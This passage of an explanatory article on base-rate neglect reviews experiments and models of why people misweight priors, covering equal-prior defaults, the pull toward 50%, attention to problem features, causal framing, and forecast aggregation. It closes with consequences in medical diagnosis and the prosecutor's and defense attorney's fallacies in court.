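The fourth study asked people to choose between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular stock rose more than the other 29 in its index. In the original 2003 study, 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested thirty, a difference that was only just significant. The replication did not find this effect, with 21% and 24% taking the bet, respectively. The original participants had a chance of winning real money and the new ones did not, which could have affected the results.

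The choices and the estimates also suggest that few people believed the probability was 1/2. A 50% chance of $50 is worth $25 on average, so most people who believed they had that chance should have preferred the bet to $10. But about four out of five chose the $10 even when the wording suggested two possibilities. In the replication, only 19% of people who got the two-way question about Sunday gave an estimate within 5 points of 50%, while 34% were within 5 points of 1/7. So the wording affects people's answers, but many people think of the seven days however the question is phrased.

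The job question is the closest to a base-rate problem. Participants learned that a company would make offers to 10 of 100 applicants, and read part of a letter that described one applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The base rate is 10%, which is also the prior if every applicant is equally likely to get an offer. Treating "offer" and "no offer" as equally likely gives a prior of 50%. A preference for equal probabilities can therefore lead someone to the base rate or away from it, depending on whether they apply it to the applicants or to the two outcomes.

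We can estimate how much the wording changed the prior in the same way as for the engineers and lawyers. If people had fully switched from a prior of 10% to one of 50%, their posterior odds would have risen by a factor of 9. The medians of 50% and 70% correspond to odds of 1 to 1 and 7 to 3, which differ by a factor of 2.3, so the shift was substantial but far from complete.

### Do experts do this too?

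In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggest that people start by giving every item on a list the same probability, then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. In five studies, people's answers were too close to uniform over whatever list the researchers gave them. The bias was smaller for people who knew more about the subject, as we would expect if knowledge drives the adjustment. But even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities, showed the bias.

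*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) cites similar findings for professional forecasters, lawyers, doctors, options traders and car mechanics. In the study of mechanics, from 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people lists of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". When the researchers removed some of the specific reasons, people should have moved the probability of those reasons to "all other problems", but they moved much too little. This makes sense if people start by giving each item an equal share, because "all other problems" is a single item however many problems it covers.

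A reason may also seem more probable just because the list brings it to mind, or people may assume that a researcher would list only important reasons. Fox and Clemen argue that such explanations can't fully account for their results. Whatever the cause, an expert who is given a list of hypotheses and asked for their probabilities is likely to assign too little to the catch-all hypothesis.

### Unsure people answer closer to 50%

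A person can also have a reasonable prior, use the evidence, and still report a number too close to 50%. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, offer a model of how this could happen. Someone facing a hard problem has a default answer, which they would give without thinking, and a rough calculation of the correct one. The less precise the calculation, the more they rely on the default. If w is the weight on the calculation, then on average

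answer = w × correct answer + (1 − w) × default

With a default of 50% and a w of 0.7, someone reports 78% when the correct answer is 90%, and 22% when it is 10%.

Enke and Graeber tested this in online experiments with over 3,000 participants. In the main experiment on beliefs, 500 people saw problems about two bags of red and blue balls. The prior for one bag ranged from 1% to 99%, and people saw one, three or five balls before they gave a probability. They also said how certain they were that their answer was within 1 percentage point of the statistically correct one. In 93% of cases they were not completely certain. Enke and Graeber treat this stated uncertainty as a sign of how imprecise people's calculations were. They leave open whether being aware of possible errors itself affects people's answers.

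The less certain people were, the closer to 50% they answered. When the correct answer was 10 points higher, the average answer was about 7 points higher among people who reported no uncertainty and about 5 points higher among people who reported 50% uncertainty. In Grether's equation, the weight on the prior fell from 0.69 to 0.43, and the weight on the evidence fell from 0.37 to about 0.27. A single tendency to answer closer to 50% can therefore look like both base-rate neglect (too little weight on the prior) and conservatism (too little weight on the evidence).

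To test whether difficulty causes this pull, Enke and Graeber made some problems harder without changing the correct answer. For example, they replaced simple percentages with arithmetic, writing 10% as (7 × 6/2 − 11)%. This raised people's uncertainty by 48% in the belief problems and moved their answers closer to the middle. Because the researchers randomly chose who got the harder problems, this is better evidence than the correlation between certainty and accuracy. It also counts against the idea that each person gives priors a fixed weight, since that weight should not depend on how a percentage is written.

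The theory also helps explain why people do worse with larger samples. They are more certain of their answers after one blue ball than after two blue balls and one red, although both samples justify the same posterior. The model therefore predicts that their answers will be closer to 50% after the three balls.

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. The people who said they were certain still gave the prior only about 70% of its proper weight and the evidence less than 40%. They may have been overconfident or made errors unrelated to a default. The formula could also describe people who sometimes give up and guess at random. If the guesses average 50%, the group's answers will move toward 50% even though no one was aiming for it.

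A pull toward 50% could raise the correct answer to the cab problem from 41% to at most 50%, not the 80% that people typically give. In the mammogram problem, it could raise 7.8% to 18% or 30%, but not to 80%. To get that high, someone has to make another mistake first, such as assuming equal priors or repeating the likelihood. The pull can then shift the mistaken answer. A doctor who assumes equal priors gets 89%, and moving a quarter of the way toward 50% changes this to about 79%, close to what the doctors in Eddy's informal sample said. So people may be assuming equal priors in the mammogram problem even though their usual answer is below 89%.

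Assuming equal priors can't explain the conservatism in Edwards's urn problem, because the priors there were equal. A pull toward 50% could contribute, as could underweighting the evidence.

### Changing the number of answers

If the default is an equal share, it should depend on how many possibilities the question offers. Enke and Graeber tried increasing the number from two to ten and got mixed results. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found clearer effects in four settings. In one, 104 people in a Swiss laboratory estimated the probability that a ball had come from urn A. Sometimes the only alternative was urn B, and sometimes Zihlmann split urn B into two identical urns, B and C, with the same total probability. The split didn't change the probability of urn A, but it lowered the average estimate from 50% to 45%.

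Participants earned money for accurate answers, and the payment rule was the same in both versions. The other three settings also used questions that offered either more or fewer categories for the same event:

| Question | Average answer, fewer categories | Average answer, more categories |
|---|---|---|
| Was it urn A? | 50% | 45% |
| Will I rank first in a group of four? | 38% | 22% |
| Will this team win? (sports bettors) | 46% | 38% |
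| Will inflation be between −2% and 2%? (German households) | 9% | 6% |

Answers to the second question show how much this can affect a study's conclusions. On average, people in a group of four have a 25% chance of ranking first. Those who only had to say whether they would rank first averaged 38% and looked overconfident. Those who gave a probability for each of the four ranks averaged 22%, which was not significantly different from 25%.

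Zihlmann calculates how much weight people give to the default by dividing the change in their answers by the change in the equal share. Splitting urn B lowered the equal share for urn A from 1/2 to 1/3, or by about 17 percentage points, and the answers changed by about 4.5 points, which gives a weight of about a quarter. For the ranking question, the equal share changed by 25 points and the answers by 16, so the same calculation gives a weight of nearly two thirds. People may rely on the default more when they have little to calculate from.

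Once we know the weight, we can subtract the default's contribution and estimate what people would have said without it. For the ranking question, this gives about 17% with either set of categories, so people may have been underconfident. The agreement between the two versions isn't evidence for the method, because we choose the weight that makes them agree. A better test is whether the corrected answers are more accurate. For the urns, about 80% of the corrected answers were at least as close to the correct posterior as the originals. But the average error fell significantly only when Zihlmann left out answers that were probably slips, such as giving the probability of the wrong urn.

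Zihlmann assumes that people have an underlying belief that doesn't depend on the number of categories. The urn experiment can't confirm this, because people who saw three urns may have started with a lower prior for urn A and then updated correctly. Strong evidence would help distinguish a lower prior from a pull toward 50%. If the correct posterior is 99%, a moderate change in the prior hardly affects it, but a pull one quarter of the way toward 50% would lower the answer to about 87%.

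Suleymanov also separates what people believe from what they report. The flattening works as it did for the drawer of coins, by raising each probability to a power and rescaling, but here it changes only the reported probabilities. Suleymanov interprets this as a compromise between accuracy and a wish to remain noncommittal.

The formula can reproduce some of the results in the replication by Ding and Feldman. Suppose people think each day has a 1/7 chance of being the hottest. With a power of 0.65, the formula predicts they will report 24% for Sunday if the question offers two options and 14% if it offers seven, compared with medians of 24% and 15%. The same power gives 10% and 3% for IBM, where the medians were 10% and 5%. On this account, people who answered 24% believed the chance was 1/7 and hedged, rather than having a prior of 1/2 or even 24%. The agreement is encouraging, but I chose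 the power to fit the first median, and a group's median may not describe any individual.

Suleymanov applied the formula to an earlier experiment on coin tosses. Using the same power for every list of options fitted some lists poorly, and assuming that people reported the correct probabilities fitted those lists better. Allowing a different power for each list fitted well. Different powers make sense if people are more confident about some lists than others, but a model with more adjustable numbers will fit better even if it is wrong.

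### When 50% isn't the default

In most of these experiments, people have no prior opinion about the urns or bags. When they do have one, it can replace equal probabilities as the default. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026), in *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*, asked 1,036 Americans to predict inflation, showed them a professional forecast, and let them revise their predictions. People revised less when the forecast came in a more complicated form, so difficulty made them rely more on their prior, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect. But the complicated forecasts did not significantly increase the uncertainty people reported, so this study supports only part of Enke and Graeber's explanation.

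People don't seem to default to the stated base rate in a word problem the way they default to 50%, perhaps because it is just another number on the page. The default may also depend on the story. In urn problems, a noticeable group of people answer exactly 50%, but this group nearly vanished when researchers put the same numbers into a story about cabs. The arithmetic was no easier, so its difficulty alone can't explain why people choose 50%. Two urns may look like the two sides of a coin, while the cab story includes a witness who is right 80% of the time. If people were just as unsure about the cabs as about the urns, this would suggest that uncertainty makes them look for an easy answer and the wording determines whether they settle on 50% or 80%. Researchers could check this by asking people how certain they are in both versions.

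## Why does a stated base rate drop out of the answer?

A good explanation of base-rate neglect also has to account for people who rely on the prior and ignore the evidence, because rewording a problem can move the same person from one error to the other. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people a problem about urns and another 199 people a problem with the same numbers about cabs.

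In the urn version, urn A is 80% green and 20% blue, and urn B is the reverse. A computer picks urn A with probability 25% and urn B with probability 75%, then draws a ball from it, which is green. In the cab version, 25% of the cabs are Green and 75% are Blue. A witness who identifies each color correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Green. The probability of urn A, or of a Green cab, is

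0.25 × 0.80 / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 57%

Answers to the urn problem averaged 52%, which looks fairly accurate, but they clustered at 25% (the prior), 50% and 80% (the likelihood). In the cab problem, many more people answered 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. When the same people solved both problems, much of the change came from those who answered 25% for the urns and 80% for the cabs. If each person gives the prior a fixed weight, as in Grether's equation, that switch can't happen.

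### What people notice

Bordalo and colleagues explain the switch by attention. The urn problem has several features a person could focus on, and people tend to pick one and use only the number that goes with it:

| What the person notices | Question they end up answering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of urn and the color of the ball | Which urn did this green ball come from? | 57% |
| Only the choice of urn | How often does the computer pick urn A? | 25% |
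| Only the color of the ball | Which urn is more likely to yield a green ball? | 80% |
| Only whether the ball matches its urn | How often does a ball have its urn's main color? | 80% |
| None of these | Could it be either urn? | 50% |

Someone who notices only the color compares 80% with 20%, which gives the equal-prior answer. Someone who notices only the match gives the share of all balls that have their urn's main color, just as a person might repeat the witness's accuracy in the cab problem. Both get 80% because the numbers are symmetrical, so neither the experiment nor the original cab problem can distinguish between them.

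In this model, one of two things that draw attention to a feature is its contrast, or how strongly it favors one hypothesis when considered alone. Contrast is the difference between the two hypotheses' probabilities divided by their sum. The choice of urn has a contrast of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the color has a contrast of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Someone who uses both features compares 0.20 for urn A with 0.15 for urn B, a contrast of only 0.05/0.35, or 0.14. The correct calculation therefore attracts little attention when the prior and the evidence favor different hypotheses, as they do in most of the classic problems.

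The other is prominence, or how readily the wording brings a feature to mind. The urn problem describes the contents of each urn separately and asks about "A versus B", which emphasizes the urns. The cab problem describes how often the witness is right and asks whether the cab was the color he reported.

To test the effect of contrast, the researchers set the prior for urn A at 15% and raised the likelihood from 70% to 90%. The share of people who answered with the likelihood rose from 16% to 23%, and the share who answered with the prior fell from 33% to 23%. In both versions, about one person in ten came close to the correct answer. The stronger evidence led more people to drop the prior, although under Bayes' theorem it should change the answer without making the prior less relevant.

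To test the effect of prominence, the researchers reworded the urn problem without changing its numbers. They called the urns a "Green Jar" and a "Blue Jar" and wrote that a marble matched the color of its jar about 80% of the time. The ratio of people who answered with the likelihood to people who answered with the prior was 0.8 with the ordinary wording and 2.2 with the new wording. The researchers also made the witness in the cab problem less prominent by describing him as "very unreliable" because he was right only about 80% of the time. More people then answered with the prior. This second test is less convincing, because a reader could reasonably take "very unreliable" as a hint to trust the witness less than they would trust someone who is right 80% of the time.

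The researchers also asked people how they had reached their answers, first in their own words and then by choosing from a list of features. People who chose only the urn were about 42 percentage points more likely than others to answer with the prior. Some may have picked whichever feature fitted the answer they had given. But the researchers assigned the new wording for the jars at random, and it changed these reports too. The share who reported attending only to the match rose from 7% to 18%, and the share who reported attending to both the urn and the color fell from 22% to 4%. So the wording affects both what people say they noticed and what they answer, although this doesn't prove that what they say they noticed causes their answer.

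Whether people consider the alternative hypothesis also affects their answers. When the question asked only for the probability that the ball came from urn A, without mentioning urn B, the share of people who answered 20% rose from 7% to 19%. That figure is the prior times the likelihood, 0.25 × 0.80, without the division by P(D). It is below the prior of 25%, even though a green ball favors urn A and should raise the probability. P(D) depends partly on how often urn B would produce a green ball, which a person who forgets urn B has no reason to consider.

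The model assumes that people either use a number fully or ignore it, so it can't explain individuals who give the prior part of its proper weight. Bordalo and colleagues found that between 22% and 32% of answers, depending on the version, matched none of the predicted values. The model also has no rule for working out how prominent a feature will be. The researchers choose the wording by intuition and then check their choice by measuring attention, so the model is better at explaining why people answer two problems differently than at predicting their answers to a new one.

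### Judging by similarity

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge by representativeness, meaning that they estimate how probable it is that someone is an engineer by how closely he resembles a typical engineer. Jack resembles an engineer just as much whether the group contains 30 engineers or 70, so someone who judges by similarity will give the same probability for both groups.

The idea that people judge probability by similarity fits the early experiments well. In the study of Tom W., people thought he was most likely to be studying the fields whose students a separate group thought he most resembled. Similarity also explains the median answer of 50% for Dick, who resembles engineers and lawyers equally. It can also explain why people ignored the number of cards in a sample, since a sample split 40 to 20 resembles a deck with a 2 to 1 mixture no more closely than a sample split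 4 to 2 does.

Kahneman and Tversky called such shortcuts heuristics and considered them generally useful but prone to particular mistakes. Similarity is often a reasonable guide because it roughly tracks the likelihood. A description that fits most engineers and few lawyers is good evidence that someone is an engineer.

But similarity can't explain why so many people answered 25% in the urn problem. A green ball resembles the contents of the mostly green urn, so people who judge by similarity should favor that urn. Similarity also can't explain why people answer the urn and cab problems differently, unless something, possibly attention, makes them rely on it more with cabs. Bordalo and colleagues treat the "match" between a ball and its urn, which is a kind of similarity, as one of several features that compete for attention. Representativeness is therefore a special case of their account.

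Another version of the cab problem is harder to explain by resemblance. *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning* (Krynski, 2006) describes how Tversky and Kahneman changed the base rate so that the two companies were about equal in size, but Green cabs were involved in 85% of accidents and Blue cabs in 15%. The witness, the numbers, and the resemblance between his report and a Blue cab stayed the same, but the median answer fell from 80% to 60%, closer to the correct 41%.

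### Looking for causes

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people use a base rate when they can see it as a cause. If Green cabs have more accidents, their drivers may be reckless, and reckless driving could have caused this accident. The number of Green cabs in a city doesn't seem to cause any particular accident.

Icek Ajzen had made a similar proposal in 1977, with an exam as the example. If most students failed because the exam was hard, people take the low pass rate into account when they judge whether a particular student passed. If the pass rate is low only because a psychologist chose mostly failing students to interview, people tend to ignore it, even though it is just as informative about a student from that group.

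Krynski finds these proposals too vague. Cancer has causes too, such as genes and diet, so by their logic people should use its base rate in the mammogram problem. And anyone who wonders whether a cough comes from a cold or from lung cancer will consider how common each illness is. Krynski also finds the inverse fallacy unsatisfying as an explanation. Nearly everyone in a plane crash dies, but nobody concludes that nearly everyone who dies was in a plane crash. People seem to confuse the two probabilities only when they expect them to be similar, and that expectation needs explaining.

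Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people reason in three steps. They build a mental model of what causes what, attach the numbers in the problem to parts of that model, and then calculate. In the mammogram problem, people can easily attach the 80% to cancer, which causes positive results. They have nowhere to attach the false positive rate, because the problem includes no cause for a positive result in a healthy woman. They may then fall back on a simpler calculation, such as subtracting that rate from the 80%.

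If this is right, stating a cause for the false positives should help, even if the base rate stays the same. Krynski and Tenenbaum tested this in 2007, as McNair and Feeney (2014) describe in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?* In the standard version of their problem, 1% of women had cancer. 80% of women with cancer tested positive, and so did 15% of women without it. In the causal version, 30% of women had a benign cyst and half of those tested positive, which also makes 15%. The correct answer is about 5% in both versions.

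About 15% of people answered the standard version correctly, compared with about 45% for the causal version. Base-rate neglect fell from about 30% of answers to under 10%. The base rate was worded identically in both versions, so the improvement could not have come from making the base rate more vivid or relevant.

McNair and Feeney found weaker effects than Krynski and Tenenbaum had in 2007. In their first experiment, 64 people solved problems while trying to remember patterns of dots. Adding a cause for the false positives made base-rate neglect about half as common but did not produce more correct answers. A second experiment, with 100 people and no memory task, did find an improvement. Among participants who came up with their own answers, 24% of answers were within 5 percentage points of the correct one in the causal version, compared with 11% in the standard version. When the researchers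 counted only exact answers, as Krynski and Tenenbaum had done, the figures were 4% and 2%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A third experiment also found an improvement, but again fewer correct answers than in the 2007 study.

Explaining the false positives probably helps, but most people still get the wrong answer. Very few people combine the prior with the likelihood in the urn problem either, which is also difficult for the causal account to explain. The computer picks an urn and the ball comes out of it, so every number has a clear place in the story, and people should do well if the causal account is right.

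### Reporting the strength of the evidence

A fourth explanation is that people report the strength of the evidence instead of the probability of the hypothesis. They would then leave out the base rate because it doesn't affect the strength of the evidence.

*Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* defends a philosophical explanation, using tuberculosis as an example. An X-ray is positive for 73% of people who have the disease and 2.85% of people who don't, so a positive result multiplies the odds of tuberculosis by nearly 26. With a base rate of 9.3 per 100,000, the posterior is still only about 0.24%. Someone who treats the positive X-ray as strong evidence is right, but is mistaken to take the strength of that evidence as the probability of having the disease.

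This is a charitable view of the error, and it explains why wrong answers can feel so convincing. But the article doesn't test it, and it doesn't fully explain the numbers people give. The questions ask for a percentage, so people would have to convert "26 times" into one. The natural conversion treats it as odds of 26 to 1, which gives 96%, the equal-prior answer. In the mammogram problem, the same conversion gives 89%. Answers usually range from 70% to 90%, so the conversion doesn't explain the lower ones.

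Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas (2024), in *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning*, point out that strength of evidence could also explain the experiment with cysts. In the standard version, the only alternative to cancer is "no cancer", and a positive result counts against it. In the causal version, the alternative is a cyst, which a positive result strongly supports. With the numbers from 2007, and assuming that no woman has both cancer and a cyst, the likelihood ratio is about 5 for cancer and about 44 for a cyst. People who judge only by the strength of evidence would therefore also be less confident of cancer in the causal version.

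To separate the two explanations, the researchers told 400 people a story about a village in ancient Mesopotamia. Each year 100 men take part in a parade, and 50 of them become its leaders and wear red masks. Participants learned how many Youths and Elders got through each step, then estimated the probability that a man in a red mask was a Youth. The numbers came in two versions, and a diagram in each showed the men so that participants could simply count them:

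| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Youths and Elders in the parade | 70 and 30 | 40 and 60 |
| Share of each who became leaders | 43% and 67% | 75% and 33% |
| Youths and Elders among the leaders | 30 and 20 | 30 and 20 |
| Correct probability of a Youth | 60% | 60% |
| Equal-prior answer | 39% | 69% |

The researchers also varied whether age had a causal role. In some stories a priestess chose the 100 men partly by age, and in others a blindfolded child drew their names from a chalice. To become leaders, the men either threw darts at a bull, which was easier for one age group, or planted staffs in the ground and hoped the bull wouldn't trample them.

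If people reason correctly about causes, they should answer 60% in both versions whenever age matters at both steps. If they judge by the strength of the evidence, their answers should be higher in version 2 whatever the story. The 352 people who passed the comprehension checks gave higher answers in version 2. Giving the base rate a cause had only a weak effect and did not make the answers more accurate. Giving the evidence a cause had a clearer effect. It moved answers further toward the age group the evidence favored, which made them less accurate.

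These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people use a base rate properly once it has a cause. They conflict less with Krynski and Tenenbaum's result with cysts, because the village story has no counterpart to an unexplained false positive. Konuk and colleagues favor a combination of the two accounts, in which people judge by the strength of the evidence and do so more when it has a causal explanation. They also suggest that people may pay more attention to causal information, which is close to Bordalo and colleagues' explanation of the urns and cabs.

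After answering, participants recalled the numbers from the story. Their recalled base rates hardly predicted their answers. Their recalled likelihood for Youths predicted the answers well, but the likelihood ratio did so equally well. As with the mammogram, more than one mistake fits the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether people were judging the strength of the evidence or repeating a likelihood.

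The strength of the evidence also can't explain answers that ignore the evidence or misread its direction. In the urn problem, a person who answers 25% has ignored the green ball, and one who answers 20% has counted it against urn A even though it favors urn A.

### When the base rate doesn't fit the case

Some people may leave out the prior because they doubt that it applies. In the original cab problem, the share of Blue cabs in the city is only a rough guide to their share on that street at night or in accidents.

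With 15 Blue cabs for every 85 Green ones, an answer of 80% is correct only if each Blue cab is about 5.7 times (85/15) as likely to be in such an accident as each Green cab. Nothing in the problem suggests this. Each Green cab could equally be the more likely one, and then the correct answer would be below 41%. Uncertainty about whether a base rate applies is a good reason to consider a range of priors, but it rarely justifies a prior of exactly one half.

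This kind of doubt may still explain part of the effect that Tversky and Kahneman attributed to causes. Knowing that Blue cabs are involved in 15% of accidents is more relevant to an accident than knowing that 15% of cabs are Blue, so people who gave the accident figure more weight may have been responding sensibly to better information.

Leaving out the prior is also right if someone else has already included it. Suppose the witness takes into account how rare Blue cabs are and says, "I'm 80% sure it was Blue." The 80% is then his posterior, and multiplying his odds by the prior odds would count the rarity of Blue cabs twice.

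### Counting a shared prior twice

The same problem arises when we combine several people's judgments. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a patient who gets a probability of disease from each of two doctors but doesn't know how common the disease is. Suppose 15% of people have it, and each doctor uses a different test that is 80% accurate, with independent errors. If both tests are positive, each result multiplies the prior odds of 15 to 85 by 4, so the correct probability given both is 74%.

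A simple way for the patient to combine the two opinions is to convert them to odds and multiply. The result depends on how much weight the doctors gave the prior:

| Weight on the prior | Each doctor's answer | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 33% |
| 1/2 | 63% | 74% |
| 0 | 80% | 94% |

If both doctors use Bayes' theorem correctly, the combined answer is 33%, lower than either opinion, even though each test result raised the probability of disease. This happens because multiplying the two opinions counts the rarity of the disease twice. If each doctor gives the prior half its proper weight, it is counted only once in total and the combined answer is exactly right.

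To see why, let O be the prior odds, L₁ and L₂ the two likelihood ratios, and λ the weight each doctor gives the prior. The product of the doctors' odds is

(O^λ × L₁) × (O^λ × L₂) = O^(2λ) × L₁ × L₂

The correct odds are O × L₁ × L₂, so the two are equal when λ is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the best weight for ten doctors would be 1/10.

Kong and colleagues compare ways of combining two experts' forecasts without knowing the prior. They measure each method's error as the average squared difference between its result and the forecast of someone who knows everything, and judge the method by its worst case. No method can guarantee an error below 0.0225 if both experts are perfect Bayesians, but one method brings the worst-case error almost to zero if both give the prior half its proper weight.

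This result depends on the two experts neglecting the prior to the same degree and having evidence that is independent once we know the truth. The advantage also disappears if the person combining the forecasts knows the base rate, because they can then divide out the extra copy of it.

The researchers also collected real answers to see whether neglect helps in practice. They gave 291 people problems about two boxes of red and blue balls, with priors and likelihoods that ranged from 10% to 90%. Leaving out problems with equal priors, the answers were as follows:

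| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 12% |
| Equal-prior answer | 5% |
| Between those two | 25% |
| Outside that range | 57% |

About 19% of all answers repeated the prior, so more people ignored the ball than ignored the base rate entirely. In Bar-Hillel's version of the cab problem, by contrast, 36% of people gave an answer that left out the prior. The researchers suggest the results differ because they used a much wider range of numbers than the classic problems and described boxes and balls instead of telling a story. The second reason is consistent with the experiment on urns and cabs. Most of the answers about boxes and balls were wrong in some way other than leaving out the prior, so an account that explains only why people leave it out doesn't explain most of these answers.

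The researchers estimated each person's average weight on the prior. The mean across people was 0.45, close to the ideal weight for two experts, but this was a coincidence, because individual weights clustered around 0, 0.6 and 1. The individual answers were also too erratic for the theory to apply to most of them. Simple averaging of pairs of answers gave a mean squared error of 0.063, compared with the 0.009 it would have given if everyone had answered with the correct posterior.

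Neglecting the prior helped only when all the answers being combined lay between the correct posterior and the equal-prior answer. The best method for combining such answers had an error of 0.0063, slightly lower than the 0.0068 of the best method for perfectly Bayesian answers. So a panel of forecasters who underweight a shared prior may do no harm if someone combines their forecasts the right way. But this can't be why people neglect priors in experiments, where each person answers alone and earns money for their own accuracy.

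## What does the error cost in clinics, courts and research?

In the experiments, a wrong answer cost people a small bonus at most. Doctors, jurors and researchers face similar problems with more at stake, and often nobody tells them the prior. In each field, one conditional probability is fairly easy to get, but people need a different one:

| Field | Known | Wanted | Missing prior |
|---|---|---|---|
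| Clinics | Probability of a positive test if the patient has the disease | Probability of the disease after a positive test | How common the disease is among similar patients |
| Courts | Probability of a match if someone else left the sample | Probability that someone else left it, given the match | How probable this was before the match |
| Research | Probability of a result this extreme if there is no effect | Probability that there is no effect, given the result | How often such hypotheses are true |

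### Wrong priors and wrong updating in clinics

A doctor can overestimate the probability of disease after a positive test by starting from too high a prior, giving the result too much weight, or both. The Boston question states the base rate, so it can't reveal a wrong prior. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) instead described patients and let practitioners supply their own priors. One patient was a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms of breast cancer and no particular risk factors for it.

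The 553 participants, mostly doctors in American primary care, estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio implied by a person's answers. The researchers compared this with the ratio from published studies. The table shows the median answers, with the evidence-based range in brackets. I calculated the last column by applying the published likelihood ratio to the participants' median prior.

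| Condition | Before the test | After a positive result | Correct update from their own prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 91% |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 41–63% |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood flow to the heart) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 18–23% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 69% |

Someone who started with a 5% prior for breast cancer and applied Bayes' theorem correctly would still end up at around 50%, which is far too high mainly because the prior was about 20 times too high. For ischemia, the updating was the bigger problem. A positive exercise stress test multiplies the odds by between 2 and 2.7, but the typical practitioner's answers implied a factor of 21.

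Practitioners also sometimes gave a result too little weight. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer stayed at 5% after a negative mammogram, although such a result should reduce the odds by at least three quarters.

The survey included a version of the Boston question stating that the test detects every case and that 95% of healthy people test negative. The median answer was again 95% instead of 2%, but some practitioners may have repeated the 95% given in the question.

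*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports similar questions put to 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who gave the same 95% on the Boston question. Their median prior for cervical cancer in a screening patient was 5%, while the evidence-based estimate was 0.01%. After a positive smear test, their median was 50%, while the evidence-based estimate was 0.14%. The doctors' medians imply that a positive smear multiplies the odds by 19, close to the evidence-based factor of about 14. For colorectal cancer, the doctors' factor was 13 and the evidence-based factor was 12. So the doctors judged these screening tests about right, but their priors were 500 times too high for cervical cancer and 80 times too high for colorectal cancer.

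The evidence suggested that a positive chest X-ray should raise the probability of pneumonia only from 5% to 6.2%, but the doctors' estimates rose from 20% to 85%.

Some of the benchmarks in the Istanbul study are doubtful. For COVID-19, the benchmark probability after a negative PCR test was 0.04%, down from about 50% before the test. That would require the test to miss fewer than one infection in a thousand, which is implausible for a nose or throat swab. The doctors' answer of 50% was probably still too high, but not by a factor of more than 1,000.

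Most of these scenarios didn't include the base rate, and many of the doctors probably didn't know it. Ataç and colleagues note that family physicians in Turkey usually can't get current figures on how common major diseases are. Half of the American participants were still in residency, and residents often see patients who are more likely to be ill than those in ordinary primary care. Morgan and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to teach doctors better priors than better updating.

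The overestimates matter if doctors act on them. In the American survey, 78% of respondents would treat a patient for ischemia after a positive stress test, when the probability of ischemia is at most 11%. For a man with a positive urine culture but no pain or difficulty urinating, 71% would give antibiotics. Even after a negative X-ray, 73% would give antibiotics for pneumonia. AHRQ, the American agency for research on healthcare quality, adds that a false positive can lead doctors to miss the real cause of a patient's symptoms.

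But these are questionnaire answers, and a high estimate may not be why a doctor treats. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". A doctor may also reasonably prescribe an antibiotic when pneumonia is only fairly likely, because missing it could be dangerous. Antibiotics are harder to defend for the man without symptoms, who almost certainly has no infection that needs them.

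### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose police find DNA at a crime scene, and a suspect's DNA matches it. One person in a million has a matching profile, a figure called the random-match probability. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that there is only one chance in a million that someone else left the DNA.

If five million other people could have left the DNA, about five of them would match by chance. The person who did leave it also matches, so the suspect is one of about six matching people. With no other evidence, the probability that he is the source is about 1/6, or 17%. In the odds form, the prior odds are 1 to 5 million, and the match multiplies them by a million, which gives 1 to 5. Even if he is the source, he may have left the DNA innocently.

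This is the inverse fallacy applied to "someone else left the DNA", and assuming equal priors would give almost the same answer. Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, points out that the fallacious answer is about right when the prior is 50%. The fallacy would also do little harm if other evidence, such as witnesses and phone records, put the prior at 10%, because the match would raise it to 99.999%. The danger is greatest when there is little evidence besides the DNA.

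Lawyers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the match because several other people would match too. In the example, the match raised the probability from one in five million to one in six, so it is very strong evidence. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, called this mistake the defense attorney's fallacy. They had heard it from a defense attorney, and had heard the prosecutor's fallacy from an experienced prosecutor.

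They tested both on 144 students, who read about a liquor store robbery. Before the students learned of any forensic evidence, their estimates of the probability that the suspect was guilty averaged 25%. They then learned that his hair matched one from the robber's ski mask. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if he was innocent. The others read that 2% of people have matching hair, which is about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

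| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, or 20,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Answered exactly 98% (prosecutor's fallacy) | 22% | 4% |
| Did not change their estimate (defense fallacy) | 8% | 17% |
| Average final estimate of guilt | 72% | 53% |

The wording made a large difference even though the information was equivalent. But most students committed neither fallacy, and most were too cautious. If each student had correctly updated their own prior, their estimates would have averaged 93%, but they averaged 63%.

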